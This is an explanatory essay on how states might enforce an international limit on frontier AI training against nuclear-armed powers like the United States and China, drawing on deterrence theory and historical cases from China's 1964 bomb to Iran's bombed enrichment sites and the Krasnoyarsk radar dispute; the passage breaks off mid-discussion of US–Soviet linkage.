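# Enforcing AI Limits Against Nuclear-Armed Great Powers

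## Why nuclear weapons complicate enforcement of AI limits

An international limit on AI development is an agreement between states not to build certain AI systems, or not to build them until they meet some safety condition. Most proposals aim to prevent superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Enforcement is what other states do to stop or punish a country that breaks the limit. Against a small country, enforcement would look much like it does for other treaties. But the two countries that lead in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

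Suppose the United States and China have brought most of the world into an agreement to limit AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft of one, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China forbids training runs (the computation that produces an AI model) above a set size and tracks the specialised chips that such runs need. Now suppose that the agreement has worked for three years, and one of the two governments announces that it will train beyond the limit. Perhaps its scientists believe they have solved the safety problem, or perhaps it accuses the other government of cheating. It says openly that the run will start in the spring, and the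 location of the site is public.

As of December 2026, there is no binding international limit on frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. The US–China talks of 2026 did not produce one, and Scher and colleagues wrote that the political will for their own draft was missing.

### Finding a violation and stopping one

Much of the work on AI treaties concerns verification, or how each party checks that the others comply. Scher and colleagues propose combining supply-chain records, power-consumption monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers and espionage. These methods help establish whether a party is cheating, but in the scenario above, everybody already knows that one is.

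A government that cheats in secret has something to lose from exposure, and if caught it can blame an overzealous laboratory, close the project and keep some of its good name. A government that announces its breach has presumably already weighed the likely response, and would have to back down in public. A secret project that continues after its discovery becomes an open violation, and a state that formally withdraws from the agreement before it starts training leaves the others with much the same practical problem. The limit could therefore fail even if verification worked perfectly. Good verification does give other states more of the breakout time in which to respond, meaning the interval between a state's decision to break a limit and its success in building what the limit forbids.

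The other states then need a way to use that time. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, reviews the possible penalties in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Compliant states could stop exporting chips to the violator, or switch off chips remotely if the hardware allowed it. They could add tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans or a full embargo. For extreme cases, Brundage includes a credible threat of "security actions" by a coalition. Scher and colleagues expect that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could suppress dangerous AI work elsewhere, which seems plausible against most countries. But if one of those two is the violator, the coalition loses perhaps half its strength, and threatening "security actions" means threatening war against a nuclear power.

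### What a second strike does

Deterrence means persuading an adversary not to act, by making the action look likely to fail or to bring them more harm than it is worth. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained that nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, neither can start a nuclear war and expect to escape destruction.

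A state's ability to retaliate depends much more on how many of its weapons would survive an attack than on how many it owns. Britain puts all of its warheads on submarines. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, and the United States combines submarines with bombers and missiles in hardened silos. To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find every submarine and truck at about the same moment. Missing one submarine would be enough for the attack to fail, since according to Winter-Levy a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker could instead try to cut the links between leaders and their weapons, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation.

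The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI itself is unlikely to make any of these methods work. A disarming strike needs thousands of uncertain steps to go right together, and nobody can rehearse it. Defenders can also add decoys, isolate their command systems from outside networks, or deliver bombs by means other than missiles. Lalwani is more cautious about a very fast jump in AI capability, which could leave the weaker side no time for such countermeasures.

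Fearon argues more broadly that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger party tends to win. He compares conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a side with more tanks and money.

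Nine states can take part in such an auction. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimated their arsenals as of January 2026 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI):

| State | Warheads available for use | Total, with retired warheads | Veto in the UN Security Council |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Yes |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Yes |
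| China | 620 | 620 | Yes |
| France | 290 | 370 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Yes |
| India | 190 | 190 | No |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | No |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | No |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | No |

China has about 620 usable warheads, roughly a sixth as many as the United States. This advantage hardly helps the United States enforce an AI limit, since even a small fraction of China's warheads could destroy the largest American cities.

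### Credible threats and escalation

Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state does. A threat deters only if the other side believes it, and carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed state may be suicidal. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) gives the example of Ukraine. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading in 2022, because the stakes for Americans were too low for anyone to believe that Washington would risk a Russian counterstrike.

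In a dispute over AI, both sides would find it hard to make nuclear threats credible. An enforcer would struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over a training run, and the violator could hardly threaten to answer every blocked chip shipment or hacked server with a nuclear missile. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, is certain that some threshold exists below which limited or ambiguous attacks would carry little or no risk of a nuclear response. He adds that its location will probably be uncertain in advance, and not only to the attacker. Any hope of coercing a nuclear-armed violator depends on staying below that threshold, which nobody has measured.

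A non-nuclear attack can escalate into a wider or nuclear war without anyone having planned it. Suppose the enforcer destroys a data centre with conventional missiles. The violator, unwilling to leave an attack on its homeland unanswered, strikes the bases that launched them. The enforcer now wants to destroy the launchers that threaten those bases, and some of them may carry nuclear weapons. Several states field missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so neither an attacker choosing targets nor a defender watching a launch can always tell whether a missile is nuclear.

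There is also very little time to work it out. Kristensen and Korda report US Defense Department assessments that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China could probably then launch a counterstrike before the first impact. China reaffirmed in November 2025 that it would never use nuclear weapons first, but a country planning to bomb Chinese data centres would have to risk its own cities by trusting that promise. Russia makes no such promise, and in 2024 it appeared to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

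Still, nuclear-armed states have been attacked with conventional weapons without nuclear war following. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers in 2025. In May of that year, India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) reports that both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. These cases show that a nuclear arsenal does not make a country immune to attack, but they are weaker evidence that force could hold a great power to an AI limit. The fighting between India and Pakistan was brief, and both governments could stop once they had made their point. An enforcer would have to keep attacking, or threatening to, for as long as the violator was willing to rebuild.

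### Why AI projects make targets

An enforcer can attack advanced AI development because it depends on more than code. At present, frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain and use large amounts of electricity. Scher and colleagues rely on these facts for verification, but the same facts would help an enforcer choose targets. Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power plants and transmission lines among the possible targets, along with the AI models themselves and the people who build them. The means of attack include missiles, cyberattack, sabotage and assassination.

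On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the facilities went offline and that banking and payment services failed. So a state with fairly cheap drones can disable a modern data centre. But the Emirates and Bahrain have no nuclear weapons, and Amazon could advise its customers to move their work to other regions.

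A training run that uses thousands of chips at once is harder to move than a bank's payment system. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, and a developer with a saved copy and spare chips elsewhere could resume training. Bombing one site would therefore delay the training, and the length of the delay would depend on how many other suitable sites the violator has.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hitting only the few sites large enough for a forbidden training run might be enough today, but this will become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly raise what a model can do with a given amount of computation, so work that needs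 a giant facility now may later fit into a much smaller one. Their draft restricts research into algorithms partly for this reason.

A determined government could also prepare by burying its data centres, spreading its chips over many locations, or placing some of them with allies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, as part of a strategy for avoiding disaster during the transition to advanced AI. The advice is sensible for that purpose, but following it would also make an American violation harder to stop.

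### The Security Council veto

International law has a procedure for coercing a state that endangers others. Under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council can find that a threat to the peace exists, order sanctions and authorise military force. The Charter does not define "threat to the peace", so the Council could in principle apply the phrase to a forbidden training run.

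The UN Security Council can impose coercive measures under Chapter VII of the Charter only if nine of its fifteen members vote in favour and none of the five permanent members votes against. The permanent members are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, which also have the five largest nuclear arsenals. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council is seeking a peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it is voting on coercion under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine on 25 February 2022, one day after the invasion began. The other four nuclear-armed states have no veto, and the Council has imposed sanctions on one of them, North Korea, since 2006.

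Acting without the Security Council's approval is legally difficult. The UN Charter preserves a right of self-defence against armed attack, and training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Mueller notes that striking first against an imminent attack may be legal, while a preventive war usually is not. An AI treaty could have its members accept penalties in advance, possibly including force. That might settle some of the legal argument, but it would not remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Even if the veto were abolished and the Council could lawfully order an attack on Chinese data centres, China could still respond with nuclear missiles from its submarines.

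### Consent or coercion

One view is that limits on the strongest powers can rest only on their consent, so the United States and China would keep a limit only as long as each preferred it to the alternative. Fearon gives the main reason, which is that a nuclear-armed state can respond to any kind of coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war if the issue matters enough to it. Winter-Levy describes an "upper bound" on coercion, which a rival reaches when it threatens a state's territory or the survival of its regime. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but Washington still has only limited leverage over Moscow on the issues Moscow cares about most.

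The opposing answer is that force, sabotage or economic pressure could bind a great power without its consent. An enforcer would only need to damage a complicated industrial project or cut off its supplies, which does not require conquest, and would ideally use means that stay below the nuclear threshold. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal summarised in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, relies on rivals threatening each other in this way.

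Consent and coercion can be hard to tell apart in practice, because pressure often works by changing what a government chooses. A state consents if it keeps the limit because breaking it would restart a race the state fears. If it wants to break the limit and holds back only because other states would destroy its data centres or severely restrict its trade, they have coerced it.

Which answer is right depends a good deal on how much each side thinks is at stake. A government that sees a bigger training run mainly as good for business would probably back down against a rival that sees it as a threat to human survival, so coercion might work at a tolerable risk. A government that expects superintelligence to determine whether it survives as a power would accept much more risk. Fearon thinks such expectations are exaggerated, because AI is unlikely to eliminate the ability to retaliate after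 a nuclear attack. Mueller replies, in effect, that leaders act on what they believe. The worst case is that both governments believe their survival depends on this one training run, since neither would then have much reason to back down.

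## Military force before and after a state has nuclear weapons

Governments have argued before about whether to use force to stop a rival's most prized project, usually the atomic bomb. The historical record only partly fits the rule that outsiders can bomb a weapons programme until the state has nuclear weapons and must leave it alone afterwards. Some states got the bomb without being attacked first, and some were attacked when they already had it. The rule matters for AI limits because, if it held, nobody could use military force to enforce one on the United States or China, which have both had nuclear weapons for decades.

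### China before its first test

By 1961 American intelligence knew that China was working towards its first nuclear weapon, and President John F. Kennedy thought China's first test might be the worst event of the decade. The Soviet Union had stopped helping China build the bomb. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) used declassified records to reconstruct what the US government considered doing. One official recalled Kennedy musing about sending an anonymous aeroplane to destroy China's few nuclear facilities.

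In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, listed options for action against China. They ranged from propaganda through blockade, sabotage and conventional bombing to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, General Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. It might frighten China into signing the nuclear test ban that Washington was then negotiating, but there was no guarantee that China would comply with the ban, and an American attack could bring retaliation and a wider war. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

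So the administration approached Moscow. China and the Soviet Union were formally allies, but they had fallen out badly. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security assistant, raised the Chinese programme with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963, without success. In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against it or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev did not want to discuss it. He said that a nuclear-armed China would be more restrained, because the countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. He also could not easily plot with Washington against a fellow communist state.

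American planning continued without him. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, proposed commando raids, and Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could get that far inland without China shooting them down. In December 1963, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional air attacks. It required many flights, which is probably why they also suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites.

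Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, wrote the most careful analysis in April 1964. He warned that Washington might not know about every Chinese nuclear site. China would probably rebuild underground and behind stronger air defences, so an attack might delay its programme by only four or five years. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Johnson saw benefits too, chiefly that India and Japan would have less reason to build bombs. But he expected China's leaders to stay cautious once they had a few weapons, and he did not think the threat justified the risks of an attack.

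Johnson also thought world opinion might tolerate an attack if China were openly flouting a worldwide arms control agreement. An AI treaty could give its enforcers the same kind of legitimacy. But Johnson expected that China would probably test a bomb before anyone had negotiated the arms control agreement.

On 15 September 1964, with a Chinese nuclear test apparently close, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test than make an unprovoked attack alone, and Johnson agreed. They left open bombing the nuclear sites if war broke out with China, or acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later, national security adviser McGeorge Bundy again sounded out the Soviet ambassador about joint action. The ambassador replied that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October.

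The explosion showed that an attack might have hit the wrong site. American analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium, and they had focused on a suspected reactor at Baotou. The device used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson had thought this plant was incomplete, and perhaps impossible to complete, but it had begun producing weapons-grade material in January. A commando raid on Baotou alone would have left it running.

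Gaps in intelligence, the risk of a large conventional war, the lack of Soviet support and an approaching presidential election were enough to stop the United States from bombing China. The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, and fear of nuclear retaliation played no part in its decision because China had none.

Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good. China turned out to be cautious, so their conclusion is hard to dispute in hindsight. But the American decision depended on how bad officials expected a Chinese bomb to be. George Rathjens, an arms control official, thought Robert Johnson had understated the danger, and noted that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. Someone who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would put a much higher value on four or five years of delay.

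American officials continued to discuss using force after China's first nuclear test. In November 1964 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear sites would be worth bombing if the United States began heavy air attacks on North Vietnam. In 1965 Navy officials suggested that the Navy might sink China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. China had the bomb by then but could not deliver one to the United States. A state becomes nuclear-armed with its first successful test, but it may need many more years to acquire a second-strike capability.

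### The Soviet threat to China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union seemed to be considering an attack. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet nuclear arsenal was much larger than China's, yet Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, found that nuclear weapons had little apparent influence on China's decision. Mao Zedong wanted to deter future Soviet aggression with a single limited blow. Moscow took the ambush as a sign of further attacks to come and fought back on 15 March with much heavier weapons. It then proposed talks, while Soviet radio and newspapers carried nuclear threats that Soviet officials later denied.

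China ignored the threats until August. On 13 August, Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the Xinjiang border. Soviet officials had also begun asking foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001) reproduces the American record of one such conversation, from 18 August, in which a KGB officer asked a State Department official this question. The State Department estimated the chance of a strike at less than fifty-fifty and treated the question as a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed, noting that the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly. On 27 August the director of the CIA told reporters about the Soviet inquiries, and China's leaders, who now believed the threat, ordered preparations for war.

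A Soviet strike would have had many of the drawbacks that Robert Johnson had listed, along with a new risk of nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union could not be sure of destroying every Chinese weapon, so even a conventional raid might provoke a nuclear response. American analysts also expected China to rebuild and saw a risk of a long war. Zhou Enlai, China's premier, stressed the danger of a long war when he met his Soviet counterpart, Alexei Kosygin, at Beijing airport on 11 September. He more or less admitted that China's nuclear force was small, then warned that China would treat an attack on its nuclear bases as war and fight to the end. According to Gerson, China's leaders had little confidence in their few nuclear weapons and relied mainly on the prospect of an endless conventional war to deter an attack.

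Moscow's nuclear threats got China to agree to border talks. Gerson calls this a rare case in which nuclear threats forced a state to do something, and he finds no evidence that Moscow ever seriously considered a nuclear strike. But Moscow had only asked China to negotiate. China kept its arsenal and its territorial claims, and it tested two more nuclear devices in late September.

Even this modest success nearly went wrong, because the Soviet threats meant to bring China to talks also frightened it into preparing its missiles for launch. China's leaders convinced themselves that the talks were cover for a surprise attack, and in mid-October most of them left Beijing. On 18 October Lin Biao, the defence minister, put China's nuclear forces on alert without first getting Mao's approval.

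### North Korea: a strike not made and sanctions that failed

It was unclear in 1994 whether North Korea already had a nuclear weapon. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea's Nuclear Threat Challenges the World and Tests America's Resolve* reported that South Korean officials thought it had enough plutonium for one to three bombs, while others believed it had already built one or two. North Korea belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five states to have nuclear weapons, but it had expelled the inspectors from its reactor at Yongbyon. Within months it could have extracted plutonium for about six bombs. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to an open violation of a treaty limit.

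William Perry, then the American defence secretary, and his colleague Ashton Carter prepared a plan to destroy North Korea's reactor with precision-guided bombs. According to AFP's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002), they later wrote that they had been highly confident they could do this without releasing radioactivity. They were much more worried about how North Korea would respond, and they planned to send hundreds of thousands of troops for the war that would probably follow. The Pentagon expected 52,000 American military casualties in the first three months, according to The Week's *Pentagon documents reveal how America once planned for a nuclear war*. The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* gives an estimate of up to a million military and civilian casualties on both sides. North Korea had hundreds of artillery pieces within range of Seoul. South Korea's defence minister told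 Perry that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to records released by the National Security Archive (2014).

President Bill Clinton wrote in his memoirs, quoted by the Cato Institute, that he had been determined to prevent a North Korean arsenal "even at the risk of war". He never had to act on that determination. Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and announced the outline of a deal on CNN, after which Clinton could hardly order an attack. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October 1994, North Korea froze its work at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs.

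The freeze lasted about eight years, twice the delay Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006.

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, covering heavy weapons, nuclear technology and luxury goods. North Korea kept testing, and by the end of 2017 the Council had also banned its exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited its imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. China and Russia voted for all of these sanctions. But China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, did not want the regime to collapse, and enforcement later weakened. In March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells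 in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

North Korea carried out five more tests between 2009 and 2017, and now has dozens of warheads. The sanctions may have slowed the programme by making parts and money harder to get, but they did not reverse it. A government willing to let its people go hungry to get a weapon can survive heavy economic pressure, especially if a powerful neighbour keeps some trade open.

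Nuclear weapons probably make North Korea safer from attack than it was in 1994, but the history cannot show by how much, because its artillery could already devastate Seoul before it had a tested bomb. American officials discussed limited strikes again in 2017, when North Korea had both the artillery and nuclear weapons, and again no attack followed.

### Iran: sabotage, bombing and missing uranium

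Iran had no nuclear weapons either, and unlike China and North Korea it was attacked repeatedly. The early attacks were covert. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked perhaps a thousand uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. The programme kept growing until Iran accepted limits in a 2015 agreement with six powers, and it grew again after the United States left the agreement in 2018. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade.

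On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, and the United States joined it. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reported that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, could no longer establish how much there was or where it was. Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant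 was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attacks again hit nuclear facilities (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). A ceasefire followed on 8 April, though each side accused the other of breaking it. Inspectors' access also shrank. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) said inspectors had returned to many of the sites that the June attacks had missed. A year later, Murphy reports, the only inspections of the previous quarter had taken place at the undamaged Bushehr power station. In *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2025), blamed the attacks for the situation. The Western powers answer that no technical obstacle remains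 and that Iran is stonewalling. Both could be right, since the bombing gave Iran a reason to shut inspectors out and also something to hide from the next attacker.

Iran has not tested a nuclear weapon, and the attacks probably set back its capacity to enrich uranium by years. But inspectors could measure its uranium stockpile before June 2025, and now other governments have to guess its size. Bombing a data centre might similarly delay a violator but leave the enforcer less sure how many chips it has, if the violator responded by expelling the inspectors who counted them.

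Iran was also vulnerable when Israel struck, because in 2024 Israel had damaged its air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had counted on to retaliate. The success of the strikes is therefore weak evidence that similar strikes would work against a stronger target.

### Attacks on states that have the bomb

Iran answered the June 2025 attack by firing hundreds of ballistic missiles at nuclear-armed Israel, which replied with conventional weapons. Nuclear-armed states had been attacked before. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, when Israel almost certainly had the bomb, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Both wars were over territory at the edge of the nuclear state's control or far from its homeland.

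India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, and India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as militant infrastructure. It immediately announced that it had not targeted Pakistani military facilities and did not want to escalate. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and the two sides exchanged drones and missiles. By 10 May India was striking Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan, which is close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal.

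That day Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. This looks like a nuclear signal that was quickly retracted, though it may have been confusion. A ceasefire took effect within hours, after American mediation whose importance India disputes. In four days of fighting, neither side had tried to take territory or destroy the other's nuclear forces.

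Ukraine has gone further, though it has no nuclear weapons. Its drones have struck refineries, airfields and factories deep inside Russia, and in August 2024 its army occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. On 1 June 2025 Ukrainian agents launched 117 drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, including long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. American officials thought about half that many were hit and perhaps ten destroyed.

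Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use in response to attacks on military sites if the damage would undermine its ability to retaliate. A raid on strategic bombers comes close to that description, but Russia responded with more of the conventional missiles and drones it was already firing at Ukrainian cities. It could limit itself to conventional weapons because most of its nuclear warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the raid did not hit.

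Russian nuclear threats had more effect on Ukraine's allies than on Ukraine. NATO governments sent weapons but kept their own forces out of the fighting, and for more than two years the United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia. After it lifted this restriction in November 2024, Russia fired a new nuclear-capable missile, without nuclear warheads, at the city of Dnipro, and warned the United States shortly before the launch. The allies had far more military power than Ukraine but were much less willing to use it on Russia. Ukraine would accept more risk because it was fighting for its existence and had already suffered most of what Russia could do to it by conventional means.

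### Few cases, chosen by the attackers

States have bombed nuclear programmes to end them, but only where the target had no nuclear weapons. Besides the attacks on Iran, Israel destroyed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. This pattern is consistent with nuclear weapons protecting states from attack, but there are very few cases. China in 1964 had no bomb and North Korea in 1994 had at most one or two, yet neither was attacked, in large part because of the harm expected from a conventional war.

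The list is also misleading because the attackers chose their targets. A country that can do great damage with artillery or a huge army is more likely to survive long enough to build a bomb, so nuclear-armed states would look hard to attack even if their nuclear weapons deterred nobody. The historical record may also understate deterrence, because a government that thinks an attack on a nuclear power is hopeless may never order a study of one, leaving nothing in the archives for historians to find. Even for 1969, when the Soviet Union plainly raised the possibility of such an attack, the evidence about its intentions is incomplete. The list therefore cannot be used to estimate the probability that a nuclear-armed state would tolerate an attack on its data centres.

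The attackers' aims seem more informative. India hit camps and runways, and China fought over a river island. Ukraine's raid on the bombers was much bolder, but it left Russia's nuclear deterrent largely intact. The states attacked could absorb these losses, or retaliate in kind, without giving up anything they thought their survival depended on. An attacker enforcing an AI limit, by contrast, would have to make a government abandon a project permanently.

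A violator that regarded its training run as one industrial investment among many might react roughly as Pakistan did to the damage at its air bases. If it believed the run would decide its future as a power, the closest precedent is the Soviet threat to attack China's nuclear programme in 1969. Moscow never carried out that threat, although China had only a rudimentary arsenal and could not count on any of it surviving. China's arsenal is now much larger and harder to destroy, so an attacker would face a far greater risk than in 1969.

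## Two arms treaties the Soviet Union violated

During the Cold War, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violating several arms treaties. In two cases, a radar in Siberia and a secret biological weapons programme, Moscow eventually admitted the violation. The United States could not realistically bomb a nuclear superpower over a treaty, so it had to find other ways to respond.

Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND who later ran the US arms control agency, wrote about this problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Governments were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and nearly all the debate was about how to detect secret ones. Iklé argued that detection alone would not deter a violator. A government tempted to cheat also considers how others would react if they caught it, and it may go ahead if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or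 absorb" that reaction.

Iklé had already classified the possible reactions to violations in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). He expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. Roberts (2001) reports in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* that Iklé thought economic and political sanctions would work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones. Iklé also doubted that the injured state would keep sanctions up, since it would usually have other business with the violator that seemed more important.

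The injured state could also do whatever the agreement had stopped it from doing, such as resuming its own nuclear tests. Iklé called this a restorative measure and saw that it was a weak deterrent, because a cheater who was caught would be no worse off than if there had never been an agreement, and one who escaped notice would gain an advantage. To deter cheating, the injured state had to be visibly ready to go further, with a military build-up that left the violator worse off than if it had complied. That would be expensive and risk a faster arms race, and Iklé doubted governments would do it.

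In an AI agreement, the restorative response to a forbidden training run is for everyone else to start training too. States that signed because they thought such training might kill everyone would then be adding to that danger.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 strictly limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, so that each country would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A nationwide defence would need large radars, which take years to build, so the negotiators restricted those too. Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country might be meant to guide interceptors.

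In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The radar was more than 450 miles from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of violating the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Soviet officials replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space.

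The Soviet Union built the radar to fill a gap in its warning coverage to the north-east. A legal site near Norilsk, in the Arctic, would have meant building in harsh weather with no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose a cheaper site inland. Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, gives this account, drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts who took part in the negotiations. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that a secret 1986 CIA report gave much the same explanation. In public, American officials continued to warn that the radar might be part of a nationwide missile defence.

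For several years the accusation achieved nothing. The United States raised it in the Standing Consultative Commission, which the two countries had created to discuss compliance. One American defence secretary called the commission a "diplomatic carpet" for sweeping Soviet violations under. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, notes that relations were already so bad that the dispute could hardly make them worse. Moscow complained in turn that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the treaty's ban on such radars abroad, and Washington answered that it was only modernising old ones.

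Soviet officials were more honest among themselves. In December 1986 Vitaly Katayev, who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty. The public denials were also becoming harder to maintain. In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov got permission to bring American members of Congress and journalists to the site, where the visitors took more than a thousand photographs. By then several prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara, had also called the radar a violation, so Moscow could not dismiss the charge as an invention of Reagan's hardliners.

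### What Washington withheld

Linkage means withholding something the other side wants until it concedes on another issue. The United States linked the radar to START, a proposed treaty to cut the two countries' long-range nuclear arsenals by about half. American negotiators kept working on the text, but their government refused to conclude the treaty while the radar stood.

Moscow first tried to get something in return for giving up the radar. In October 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered a one-year halt to construction, but Secretary of State George Shultz replied that only dismantling would do. A month later six senior Soviet officials suggested a fallback in a memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The Soviet Union could offer to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries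 promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. That promise would have helped to hold back Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to develop a large missile shield that worried Moscow.

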